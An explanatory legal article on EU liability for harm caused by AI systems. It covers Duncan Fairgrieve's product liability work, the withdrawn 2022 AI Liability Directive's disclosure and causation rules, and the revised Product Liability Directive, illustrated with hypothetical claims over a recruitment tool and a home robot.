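# Duncan Fairgrieve on the proposed EU AI Liability Directive and its 2025 withdrawal

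## Who Duncan Fairgrieve is and what he has said on AI liability

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems prove in court that somebody was at fault. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* recounts that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, whereas a companion reform of the law on defective products became EU law in October 2024. Duncan Fairgrieve, a comparative lawyer who works in London and Paris, had close ties to the companion reform. He has sat on a Commission expert group on product liability since 2018, and he runs a forum where the Commission's drafter came to discuss the new rules. He seems to have published nothing on the AI Liability Directive itself.

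### Fault, defect and the burden of proof

Suppose an electric heater catches fire and burns the woman who bought it. Under fault-based liability, she must prove that someone breached a duty of care, for instance that the manufacturer skipped a test a careful manufacturer would have run, and that this breach caused the fire. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the manufacturer was careless. Popat and Mallet (2022), in *Proposed EU directive on liability for defective products*, use a heater like this as their example of a claim under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under that Act, the buyer must show that the heater was defective, meaning less safe than people can generally expect, and that the defect caused her injuries.

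In either kind of claim, the claimant starts with the burden of proof, so she loses on any point the evidence leaves open. Strict liability gives her fewer points to prove, but those can still be hard. *Product liability*, a consultation opened in October 2026 by the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, notes that claimants under the 1987 Act may face significant hurdles in proving defect and causation, particularly in complex technical cases.

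The heater's thermostat could also be run by an AI system that learns the household's habits and takes updates from its developer. An engineer can find a scorched wire, but it is much harder to reconstruct what that system had learned by the night of the fire and why it left the heater on. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) lists the properties that make such cases difficult, among them complexity, opacity, limited predictability and change through updates or self-learning. In *Projets de législation européenne sur la responsabilité pour les dommages* (2022), the Italian civil lawyer Eleonora Rajneri writes that in practice, when many components and people interact, it is very hard to work out which component was defective or who should answer for it. She also stresses that a system which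 both learns and acts autonomously becomes unpredictable.

A claimant who has to prove fault must find the careless decision somewhere in months of data collection, training and updating, most of which only the developer can see. She must then show that a careful developer's thermostat would have switched the heater off. One reason the European Commission gave for its 2022 proposal was that claims over AI are harder to bring than other claims, which may deter victims from seeking compensation.

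An EU directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law by a deadline, but the national legislature chooses the form. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, which sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems, applies directly. British consumers got strict product liability through a directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 brought the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive into domestic law, as Patel and Ellis (2023) explain in *Is product safety law about to change in favour of consumers*. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies pointed out that, apart from product liability and some sector-specific exceptions, member states still made their own liability rules, including those on fault. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Regulatory Snapshot*, the AI Liability Directive would have harmonised certain aspects of those national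 fault rules, but only for AI.

### Career and the Commission's expert group

Fairgrieve studied at King's College London, the Sorbonne and Oxford. He joined the Paris Bar in 2002 and the English Bar in 2008, and practises in both cities. His chambers' profile, 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve KC (Honoris Causa)*, mentions product cases in England and France over medicines, medical devices, chemicals, yachts, cars and tobacco. It also shows a second specialism, the negligence of public authorities, on which he wrote a practitioner's text with Dan Squires and acted in a series of UK Supreme Court cases, several about the police. Although he is usually mentioned in connection with strict product liability, he has spent about as much of his career on negligence, the kind of fault-based claim that the AI Liability Directive would have made easier to prove.

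Fairgrieve is a professor of comparative law at Université Paris Dauphine and has been a fellow of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) in London since 2001. He directs the institute's Product Liability Forum, a members' group that meets to discuss product cases and law reform. With Richard Goldberg he wrote *Product Liability*, whose third edition Oxford University Press published in 2020. Most cases in the field concern medicines and medical devices, but the book's English examples also include a child's buggy, an all-terrain vehicle and a coffee cup. Fairgrieve has taken his clearest public position on whether the law that covers these physical objects also covers software.

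The Commission appointed him in 2018 to an expert group whose job, according to BIICL's *Professor Duncan Fairgrieve*, was to review how the 1985 directive was working and to draft guidance on applying it. The group had two halves with separate members, and Fairgrieve belongs to the product liability formation, which first met in June 2018. A lawyer who attended for the firm Freshfields described the meeting in Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*. The questions discussed were who should bear the risk of a defect that nobody could have foreseen when the product went on sale, whether victims should recover pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage), and whether the law should ease the burden of proof, given that consumers know so little about how new technology works. The write-up does not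 attribute any of the arguments to a named member.

The formation's guidance might have shown its members' collective view. But Rajneri, another member, reports that once the Commission leaned towards revising the directive, it left the guidance unpublished and commissioned an outside impact study.

The New Technologies Formation, the other half of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, wrote the 2019 report on liability for AI. Its proposals went well beyond guidance on an existing directive. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that carries an increased risk of harm to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It also recommended shifting the burden of proof to the defendant where a claim depends on fault and proving fault would be disproportionately difficult or expensive. CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in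 the EU* lists the formation's fifteen members, and Fairgrieve is not among them. The product liability formation, where he had a seat, sent only two institutional observers, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. His seat there is therefore not evidence that he agrees with the 2019 recommendations, though he may well agree with some of them.

### What he has written

The 1985 directive applied to "all movables", but more than thirty years later courts and scholars still had not settled whether that included downloaded software. In *Is Software a Product under the Product Liability Directive*, Fairgrieve and Rajneri (2019) surveyed the views of member states and academics and called the uncertainty "clearly an unacceptable position" given how prominent new technology had become. They wanted the Commission to resolve the question through its review of the directive and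 the guidance then in preparation, which they argued would protect consumers and give industry legal certainty.

The complaint is about leaving the question open. The reference to consumer protection suggests that the authors wanted the directive to cover software, since excluding it would hardly protect consumers, though they do not say so in their summary of the article. The answer matters to people injured by AI because, if a stand-alone program is not a product, they have no strict liability claim against its developer under the directive and will often have to prove fault, with all the difficulties of the thermostat case. If strict liability covered more software, fewer people would need help proving fault.

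The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles this by including software. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Both authors were members of the formation that advised the Commission, but it is unclear how much their article contributed to the change.

Fairgrieve published a second article in 2019, this time alone, titled *Reforming the European Product Liability Directive* and subtitled "Plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose?" (roughly, "the more things change, the more they stay the same?"). *A Broken Notion* (2020), an article on modern technology and product liability, cites it for its analysis of the Commission's 2018 review of the directive. The subtitle sounds sceptical about how much the reform would change, but it is phrased as a question, and the article came out more than three years before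 the AI proposal, so it is weak evidence of what he thought about either.

No later comment by him on AI turned up. His entry in the French academic directory Univ-droit lists his books, articles and talks up to 2025, and none of the titles mentions the AI Liability Directive. The closest is a talk he gave in Paris on 13 May 2025 on civil liability for defective products and the administrative regulation of product safety. The list also shows that he is willing to argue publicly for a particular reform. In 2021 he and three co-authors published "In favour of a bespoke COVID-19 vaccines compensation scheme" in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. He may have had no strong opinion on the AI proposal, or he may have shared one only in private meetings.

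There is no record of whether Fairgrieve thinks people harmed by AI should have to prove fault at all, or of whether he regrets the withdrawal. He agreed with his co-author Rajneri about software in 2019, but that does not commit him to her views on the rest of AI liability. In an article she wrote alone in 2022, shortly before the Commission published its proposal, Rajneri criticised the European Parliament's 2020 draft regulation on AI liability and argued that a general liability regime with real deterrent force could also lighten the compliance duties on small firms and start-ups.

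### The forum's meetings

On 30 January 2019 the forum met in London to consider whether the 1985 directive was fit for purpose given the challenges of new technology. According to the event announcement, BIICL's *PLF Meeting* (2019), a public consultation had shown concern about whether the directive suited products that perform automated tasks using algorithms, data analytics and AI. In March 2022 members heard from Mark Beamish, a Commission official working on the reform, and discussed the link between regulatory breaches and product claims (programme in BIICL's *PLF Meeting*).

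Eight weeks after the AI Liability Directive proposal came out, the forum met again, on 22 November 2022, to survey European product cases and collective redress. The AI proposal does not feature in the title of that meeting, or of any other on the list of product liability events that BIICL has published for the years from 2019 to February 2026. The revised Product Liability Directive got far more attention:

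- On 10 July 2024 members went through the final text, including its notion of a product and its rules on the burden of proof. Beamish spoke, as did the academic Geraint Howells and two speakers from industry, one from the manufacturer Vorwerk and one from the trade body MedTech Europe (BIICL's *PLF Event*).
- On 21 October 2024 an online session marked the signing of the directive. Five lawyers from different member states discussed its effects at home, Rajneri and the German tort scholar Gerhard Wagner among them (BIICL's *PLF Event* (2024)).
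- On 19 November 2025 the forum went to Brussels to look at how member states were putting the directive into national law. Beamish, by then billed as its drafter, led the debate (BIICL's *PLF Event* (2025)).

Fairgrieve is not among the announced speakers at any of these three meetings, though the two notices from 2024 give him as the person to email for a place. On 7 October 2025 he co-hosted and opened a joint meeting on regulation and litigation with the IADC, a lawyers' association, but others gave the substantive talks (BIICL, 2025). The choice of subjects suggests that he thought the revised directive worth a lot of his members' time, but it doesn't show which of its rules he liked. The forum restricts these meetings to members and guests, so anything he said from the floor is not public.

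The 2026 events focused on the UK. On 4 February the forum and the Law Commission held a joint meeting on the commission's new product liability project. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith chaired it, and the Law Commissioner Solène Rowan spoke (BIICL's *Reforming UK Product Liability Law* (2026)). On 4 June Fairgrieve joined Rowan and Prashant Popat on a panel about the future of product liability in the English courts. Freshfields' *London International Disputes Week* (2026), which announced the session, mentions AI as one reason for doubts about the present law. It gives the subject and the speakers but does not report what Fairgrieve argued.

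### The UK's own reform

Since Brexit, the revised directive applies in the UK only in Northern Ireland (Hogan Lovells, 2024), so the UK has to decide for itself how to treat software and AI. The Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027. It provisionally proposes to define "product" to include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them, which would clearly answer, for English law, the question that Fairgrieve and Rajneri raised in 2019. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, under which the court would treat the defect as proved unless the defendant showed otherwise. These changes would apply only to strict liability, so they would not help a claimant suing in negligence over an AI system. The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

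## The 2022 proposal: disclosure of evidence and the presumption of causality

The Law Commission's presumption of defect would help only people who sue over a defective product, while the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) dealt with claims that require proof of fault. Two of its nine articles contained nearly all its practical help for claimants. Article 3 would have let courts order firms to hand over evidence about certain AI systems. Article 4 would have required courts, on certain conditions, to presume one link in the causal chain between a defendant's fault and the claimant's damage.

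### Which claims it covered

The proposal applied to non-contractual, fault-based claims for damage that an AI system caused by its output, or by failing to produce an output when it should have. The defendant could be anyone at fault, whether the provider (the firm that develops a system or markets it under its own name), the deployer (the business or public body that uses it, which the proposal called the "user") or a private individual. Both people and companies could claim, an insurer that had paid a victim could take over the victim's claim, and an organisation could sue on behalf of a group. Any damage that national law compensates would count, which in some countries includes pure economic loss or harm from discrimination.

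The proposal created no new ground of liability. A claimant still needed a basis in national law or other EU law, and each member state kept its own definitions of fault, damage and causation. Member states could also keep rules more favourable to claimants. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, give the example of Article 2050 of the Italian civil code, which makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity liable for the damage it causes unless they prove they took suitable precautions. They think the article arguably covers AI already, and Italian claimants could have kept using it.

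The restriction to "non-contractual" claims would have excluded more cases in some countries than in others. Li and Schütte point out in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that French law generally bars a person from suing in tort over a matter that her contract with the defendant governs. A French business that suffered damage from AI software it had licensed might therefore have got nothing from the proposal, whereas a German business in the same position could have chosen to sue in tort.

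The proposal also excluded damage resulting from a human decision made on an AI system's advice. According to recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a court can trace such damage to a person in the ordinary way, so AI makes causation no harder to prove. On Li and Schütte's reading, a patient could have used the proposal against a doctor who got bad advice by operating a diagnostic tool wrongly, but not against one who wrongly accepted the tool's advice.

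### Article 3: getting hold of the evidence

High-risk AI systems are those in the AI Act's listed categories, such as recruitment tools and safety components. The AI Act requires their providers to keep technical documentation and logs, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let injured people seek access through the courts. It covered only high-risk systems, because firms with lower-risk systems do not have to keep comparable records.

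Someone who had not yet sued could apply to a court for a disclosure order only after asking the provider or deployer for the evidence and being refused. She also had to present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The firm's earlier refusal did not count against it.

Someone who had already sued could ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Often, though, a firm outside the lawsuit would have the evidence, for instance when a patient sues a hospital and the maker of the diagnostic tool has the logs. The court could order such a firm to disclose evidence only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

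In every case the court could order disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate, such as the part of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. It had to weigh the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information, and it could limit access to documents and hearings to a small number of people. It could also order a firm to preserve evidence.

If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court had to presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was supposed to prove. The defendant could rebut this with its own evidence. The presumption did not apply to a third party that ignored an order, or to a firm that ignored one before anybody had sued it. Li and Schütte conclude that neither would have had any incentive to comply. That goes too far, because national courts have their own means of enforcing orders, although enforcement takes claimants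 time and money (recital 21).

Varošanec and Vellinga (2023), in *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, worry that some defendants would deliberately disobey orders to disclose evidence. A firm might accept the presumption and pay compensation to protect its trade secrets, which would also hide any flaw in the system from the public and weaken the firm's motive to fix it. This seems plausible for a firm whose model is worth far more than one claim. The claimant would lose little. But the tactic would get more expensive with each new victim, because each could ask for the same evidence.

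Article 3 covered only evidence at the firm's disposal, so a provider that had broken the AI Act by keeping no logs would have had none to disclose. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Philipp Hacker (2023) proposed extending the duty of disclosure to information that the firm was legally required to have, even if it had to create the records afterwards.

### Article 4: linking the fault to the output

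A claim over AI has two causal links. The defendant's fault must have influenced what the system did, and what the system did must have caused the damage. The first is the hard one when nobody can see how the system reached its output, and it is the only one that Article 4 would have presumed. Three conditions applied:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to consist in breaching a duty directly intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
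2. It was "reasonably likely", in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The recitals give examples of the second condition. A fault probably influenced the output if someone ran the system outside its intended area of operation and the damage happened there, but probably not if the fault was a failure to register the system with an authority.

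Against the provider of a high-risk system, only five kinds of breach would have satisfied the first condition, all of them breaches of the AI Act:

- it trained the system on data that did not meet the Act's quality criteria;
- it did not design the system to be transparent enough;
- it did not design the system so that people could oversee it effectively;
- the system fell short on accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity;
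- it did not immediately correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules.

Courts also had to consider what the provider had done to manage risks. For deployers, the article listed failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it when necessary, and feeding it input data irrelevant to its purpose. This list was less restrictive than the one for providers because recital 26 also allowed breaches of other duties in EU or national law to count.

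Even if all three conditions were met, the defendant in a high-risk case could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. The European Commission hoped this would encourage firms to keep good records and disclose them. For systems outside the high-risk categories, the presumption applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove causation. She did not have to explain how the system worked or why its workings made causation harder to prove.

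Private users would have had more protection, because the presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when they were required and able to. It would not have applied to someone who only switched on a robot lawnmower as the manual describes. Hacker suggests that it would have applied if the user had put the lawnmower on a gravel path and it had thrown a pebble at a passer-by. Any defendant could have rebutted the presumption, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

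### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job. The employer screens applications with a tool it bought from a software firm, and the tool rejects her. She suspects it scores women lower than men. Recruitment tools are high-risk systems, so she could try to use both articles, with the software firm as provider and the employer as deployer.

She asks both firms for the tool's scoring records and any tests for bias, and they refuse. To get a disclosure order she now needs a plausible claim, but her evidence may be little more than a rejection email and the fact that a male friend with a weaker CV got an interview. EU discrimination law already asks claimants for facts that suggest discrimination, and Hacker reports that gathering these facts often overwhelms claimants. He would have required only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, and kept the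 plausibility test for competitors, who might be seeking trade secrets.

Suppose the court grants the order and she sues the provider. Her expert finds that women make up a small share of the training data and that the provider never checked whether this mattered. If that breaches the AI Act's data rules, she has proved the fault, and it is reasonably likely that such data influenced her score. Without the presumption of causality, she would also have to show that the same tool, trained on better data, would have let her through, which is hard because well-trained systems make mistakes too. Hacker fears that defendants would use that fact to rebut the presumption in every case, and he wanted a recital saying that it was not enough.

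By this point, however, she has the data and an expert, so the provider can argue that she is able to prove causation in the ordinary way. If the court agrees, the presumption does not apply. Successful disclosure under Article 3 could therefore have deprived her of the presumption in Article 4. Hacker reads the recitals to mean that a claimant should not have to hire expensive experts, but he accepts that the text does not rule out such a requirement.

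She would still have to prove that the tool's decision caused her damage. National law would determine whether a lost chance of a job or the discrimination itself counts as damage, and how much compensation she could receive for either.

Her claim against the employer is weaker. Perhaps the employer failed to follow an instruction to have trained staff check the results. But a check comes after the score, and Article 4 presumes only that the fault influenced the score. The employer can answer that the score would have been the same. Hacker thinks this defeats much of the provision. He finds it far-fetched to reply that earlier checks would have exposed the flaw. That reply seems stronger than he allows when the tool has already screened thousands of people, because an employer who looked at the first few hundred results might have noticed how few women got through and stopped using it.

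The applicant's whole claim could also fail if a recruiter looked at her score before rejecting her, because recital 15 would put the case outside the proposal. The AI Act requires providers to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible and deployers to carry it out. Hacker therefore feared that much of the proposal would rarely apply, even where the human simply approves whatever the tool recommends.

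It is also unclear whether discrimination counts as fault. Liability under the EU's discrimination directives does not depend on fault, so on a narrow reading Article 4 would not have applied to claims under them. The European Commission evidently meant to help such claimants, since its explanatory memorandum mentions non-discrimination among the rights that victims could enforce. Hacker believes that Article 3 at least was open to strict liability claims. But Article 1 confines disclosure to fault-based claims, and Article 2 defines a "claim for damages" in the same way. A claimant alleging discrimination would probably have had to plead an ordinary fault claim under national law as well.

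That could have been worth doing for the evidence alone, because existing discrimination law gives her no right to see the data. On the burden of proof, that law is already more generous to claimants than Article 4. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* that an employer's refusal to give information can be one of those facts.

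### Criticisms and the Commission's case

Hacker calls the two liability proposals of September 2022 "half-hearted". His main complaint about this one is that claimants would still have had to find the breach themselves unless the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. If the defendant complied by handing over a large amount of data, the claimant would have had to pay an expert to search it, with no certainty of finding anything. Hacker would also have presumed a breach after an obvious malfunction or a violation of mandatory safety rules, two triggers borrowed from the draft Product Liability Directive. Li and Schütte add that some national laws require personal blame as well as a breach to establish fault, and the claimant would have had to prove that blame separately.

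Li and Schütte also argue that, paradoxically, a claimant must prove that an AI system caused her damage before she can get the evidence that would prove it. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because Article 3 required only a plausible claim about a system "suspected of having caused damage", and the full proof came later, under Article 4.

The presumption of causality does not help an injured patient if nobody has breached a duty. Duffourc and Gerke (2023), in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, describe two medical examples. In one, an AI system predicts where a patient's cancer started, and her doctor plans the treatment around the prediction without being able to check how the system reached it. In the other, a system reads X-rays and issues the final report itself when it detects nothing abnormal. Each system makes a mistake that injures a patient.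 If the manufacturer designed and tested its system properly, and the hospital chose and used it with reasonable care, nobody has breached a duty. The patient could have sued if a human pathologist or radiologist had carelessly made the same mistake.

The examples assume that everyone involved complied with the rules, though in practice some patients would find a breach. The comparison with human doctors is also imperfect, because patients have no negligence claim when a doctor makes a reasonable error. But some errors that would be negligent if a radiologist made them are nobody's fault when software makes them. Patients harmed by those errors are worse off than before, although the European Commission had promised victims of AI the same protection as other victims. This is the most serious of the criticisms, because solving the problem would require some form of liability without fault,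 which no improvement to Articles 3 and 4 would provide.

The European Commission's impact assessment compared three options: easing the burden of proof; easing it and adding strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain risky uses; or easing it first and reviewing the case for strict liability later. The Commission chose the third. It argued that rebuttable presumptions were the least intrusive tool and that, because they already existed in national laws, they would fit in without disturbing each country's concept of fault. Reversing the burden of proof altogether would have exposed firms to more liability and might have slowed innovation. The Commission also thought that the products most likely to need strict liability, those that could endanger the public's life, health or property, were not yet widely on the market. This reason for waiting would weaken as such products spread.

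The public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The memorandum cites negative feedback from businesses as a reason for avoiding a full reversal of the burden of proof. Noto La Diega and Bezerra object that regulation exists to make firms behave responsibly when profit alone would not, so opposition from AI companies is a reason for ambitious law. They have a point, but business opposition was only one of several reasons for avoiding a full reversal. National legal traditions also differed, and a bolder text would still have needed the member states' approval.

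The economic argument for the proposal is less convincing. The European Commission cited a study's estimate that harmonised rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%, mainly because firms would face less legal uncertainty and fewer differences between countries. Yet the proposal let every member state keep its own definition of fault and adopt stricter rules. A firm selling across the EU would still have needed advice on each country's law.

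Hacker's alternative distinguishes between AI systems that should never harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI, and those that inevitably disappoint some people, such as credit scoring. He would have applied strict liability to high-risk systems of the first kind and rebuttable presumptions to the second. The injured patients would have gained most from this. The job applicant would not have had strict liability, but the court would have presumed fault as well as causation, so she would not have needed to search the training data for a breach.

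Article 5 would have required a review of whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and carry insurance. Member states would have had two years from the directive's entry into force to put it into national law, and the review was due five years after that deadline. A patient in one of Duffourc and Gerke's examples could therefore have waited about seven years for a report, which would have come with a legislative proposal only "where appropriate".

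## How the proposal fitted with the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

An injured patient would not have to wait for that review if the AI system that harmed her was a defective product. On the day it published the AI Liability Directive proposal, the European Commission also proposed to replace the 1985 rules on defective products. That second proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

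The Commission meant both directives to work alongside the AI Act. The Act requires firms to take steps to prevent harm, but it gives victims no claim for compensation. Under the revised directive, people can claim compensation for certain harms from defective products. The proposal would have made it easier to sue over other harms that were someone's fault.

The two kinds of claim could overlap. Article 2 of the revised directive does not affect claims that national law bases on something other than a defect, including claims under national rules that implement EU law. A recital in a draft from the Council of the EU named the AI Liability Directive, then still under negotiation, as one source of such rules. Someone hurt by a defective AI product could therefore have brought a defect claim against the manufacturer and a fault claim against anyone who had been careless. The revised directive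 doesn't depend on the proposal, so the withdrawal doesn't change how it works.

### What the revised directive covers

Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable thing, and adds electricity, raw materials, digital manufacturing files and software. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) says the new rules in Germany apply to apps, cloud services and AI systems, however they are delivered. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption, but he isn't sure. The directive's text supports him, because it counts commercial supply "free of charge" as making a product available on the market.

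A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, how it interacts with other products, and whether it meets cybersecurity rules. An AI system can make errors without being defective. For example, a diagnostic tool that misses one tumour in many thousands of scans may still be as safe as people can expect.

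The directive also changes when courts judge a product's safety. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another firm. A court can therefore hold the manufacturer liable for a defect that arose years after the sale, including one that a security update would have fixed.

An injured person can sue:

- the manufacturer, which includes a firm that sells another firm's product under its own name;
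- the maker of a defective component, including software or a connected digital service, that the manufacturer built in or allowed;
- the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or the firm that stores and ships the product if the EU has neither;
- a distributor that fails, within a month of her request, to name its own supplier or a liable firm in the EU, and in some cases an online marketplace that fails to do so;
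- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market.

A business that merely uses an AI system is not on this list.

Only individuals can recover damages, though an insurer or a representative can bring the claim for them. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work. Article 6 sets no minimum amount for property damage, and Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, confirm that the directive covers property damage "of any amount". Some summaries still mistakenly report a minimum, probably because the old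 law, as Januschewsky notes, required victims to bear the first €500 themselves.

### Dates and national laws

The revised directive applies to products that a firm first supplies in the EU ("places on the market") after 8 December 2026. The text originally gave the date as 9 December, as many summaries still do. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. The old directive continues to govern products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered products placed on the market that day.

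Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the following in August:

- Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.
- Twelve states had draft laws, among them Germany, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands.
- Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken first steps but published no draft.
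- Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria published a ministerial draft in October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. She has to sue under existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national wording allows. If that law has no rules on disclosure or presumptions, this may not help her much.

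### A home robot and a faulty update

Suppose a woman in Germany buys a household robot in 2027. The manufacturer is outside the EU and sells through an importer in Hamburg. One night the robot installs an update that changes how it detects obstacles. The next morning it drives into her at the top of the stairs, and she falls, breaking her wrist and her tablet.

She can sue the manufacturer, the importer or both. She can claim for her treatment, her lost wages and the tablet, even if she sometimes uses it for work, but she can't claim for the robot itself. Compensation for pain depends on national law, and Freeman and colleagues report that the German draft allowed it.

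Under the ordinary rule in Article 10, she must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Her medical records and the broken tablet prove the damage. To prove the defect unaided, she would need to find the flaw in the update, but in several situations the court must presume the defect.

Her easiest option is to show that the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she can prove that it drove straight into her while she was standing still in a well-lit hallway, she doesn't need to know anything about the update.

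The manufacturer might say instead that she stepped backwards into the robot's path. She can then ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the robot's logs, the test results for the update and complaints from other owners. Under Article 9 she first needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her injury, the time of the update and a few similar reports from other owners would probably be enough. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

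Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, her expert might be unable to explain why the robot failed to detect her. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. This matters a good deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, but may add little in Ireland, where claimants already win by showing that a fact is more likely than not. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly let member states change that threshold.

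Once the claimant has proved the defect, the court must presume the causal link if her damage is typical of such a defect. A fall after a collision is typical of a robot that cannot detect people. If she also lost family photographs from a computer in another room, she would have to prove that link separately, or show both that it was likely and that proving it was excessively difficult.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Perhaps the logs show that the robot had already stopped and she tripped over it. It can also ask the court to reduce her compensation if she contributed to the accident, for instance by taping over a sensor. But several other arguments would fail:

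- Careful testing is no defence to strict liability.
- It doesn't help that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control.
- If a hacker exploited a security flaw in the update, the hacker's part in the accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.
- A clause in the terms of sale cannot exclude liability.

As a last resort, the manufacturer can use the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the robot was under its control. The test is objective, so the defence fails if an available simulation would have exposed the flaw, even if the manufacturer never ran it. It is less clear how the defence will apply to machine learning. Developers know in general that such systems fail in unexpected ways,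 but they may have no means of finding a particular failure in advance. Finland has long excluded the defence and plans to continue, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith.

If a separate software firm wrote the update, she can sue that firm as well, and each is liable to her for the whole amount. If the robot maker compensates her, it can normally try to recover money from the software firm. Article 12 prevents this if the software firm was small and the robot maker had agreed in their contract not to pursue it. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

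Her case would be harder if the robot had reached the market in November 2026, before the new directive applied. The old directive would then govern a claim over the robot, even though the update came later. Her lawyer could argue that the update is itself a product, since software now counts as one, and that it reached the market under the new directive. A court would have to decide whether that argument succeeds, because the new directive doesn't settle it.

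The proposal would have helped her more if the robot had belonged to a home-care company. Suppose the manufacturer had warned its customers to stop using the robot after the update, and the company had ignored the warning. The company did not make, import or sell the robot, so she would have no claim against it under the revised directive. She would have to prove the company's fault under national law, and the proposal could have helped her connect that fault to what the robot did.

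### The two directives compared

| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Manufacturers, component makers and importers; other suppliers in some cases | Anyone at fault, including deployers and private users |
| Damage | Injury, property and private data; individuals only | Any damage that national law compensates; individuals and companies |
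| Fault or defect | Defect, with no need for fault | Fault |
| Disclosure | From the defendant, once there is a lawsuit; any product | From providers and deployers, even before a lawsuit or as outsiders to it; high-risk AI systems only |
| Presumptions | The defect, and its link to the damage | A breach of duty after a disobeyed order, and the link between fault and output |

For a claim that would fall under both the revised directive and the proposal, the revised directive is usually better for the victim. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the presumptions can cover both defect and causation, which are hard to prove. The proposal was more generous on disclosure in one respect, because she could have obtained evidence before deciding whether to sue, which the revised directive leaves to national law.

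Article 9 also partly answers Hacker's worry that a defendant could overwhelm a claimant with data. A court can require the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to Freeman and colleagues, the Danish draft would let courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents, whereas Finland would limit orders to how a party presents evidence it already has and would not allow fines to enforce them. After the same robot accident, a claimant could therefore get much less useful evidence in Finland than in Denmark.

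### Breach of a safety rule as evidence

The court must also presume a defect if the woman shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement. Suppose the law requires household robots to stop when they touch a person, and the update disabled that function. She must prove that the requirement applied, that the robot did not meet it, and that it exists to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, so a breach of a rule about recycling labels would not count. The presumption covers only the defect, so she must still establish that the defect caused her injury, but a collision injury is typical of a robot that does not stop on contact.

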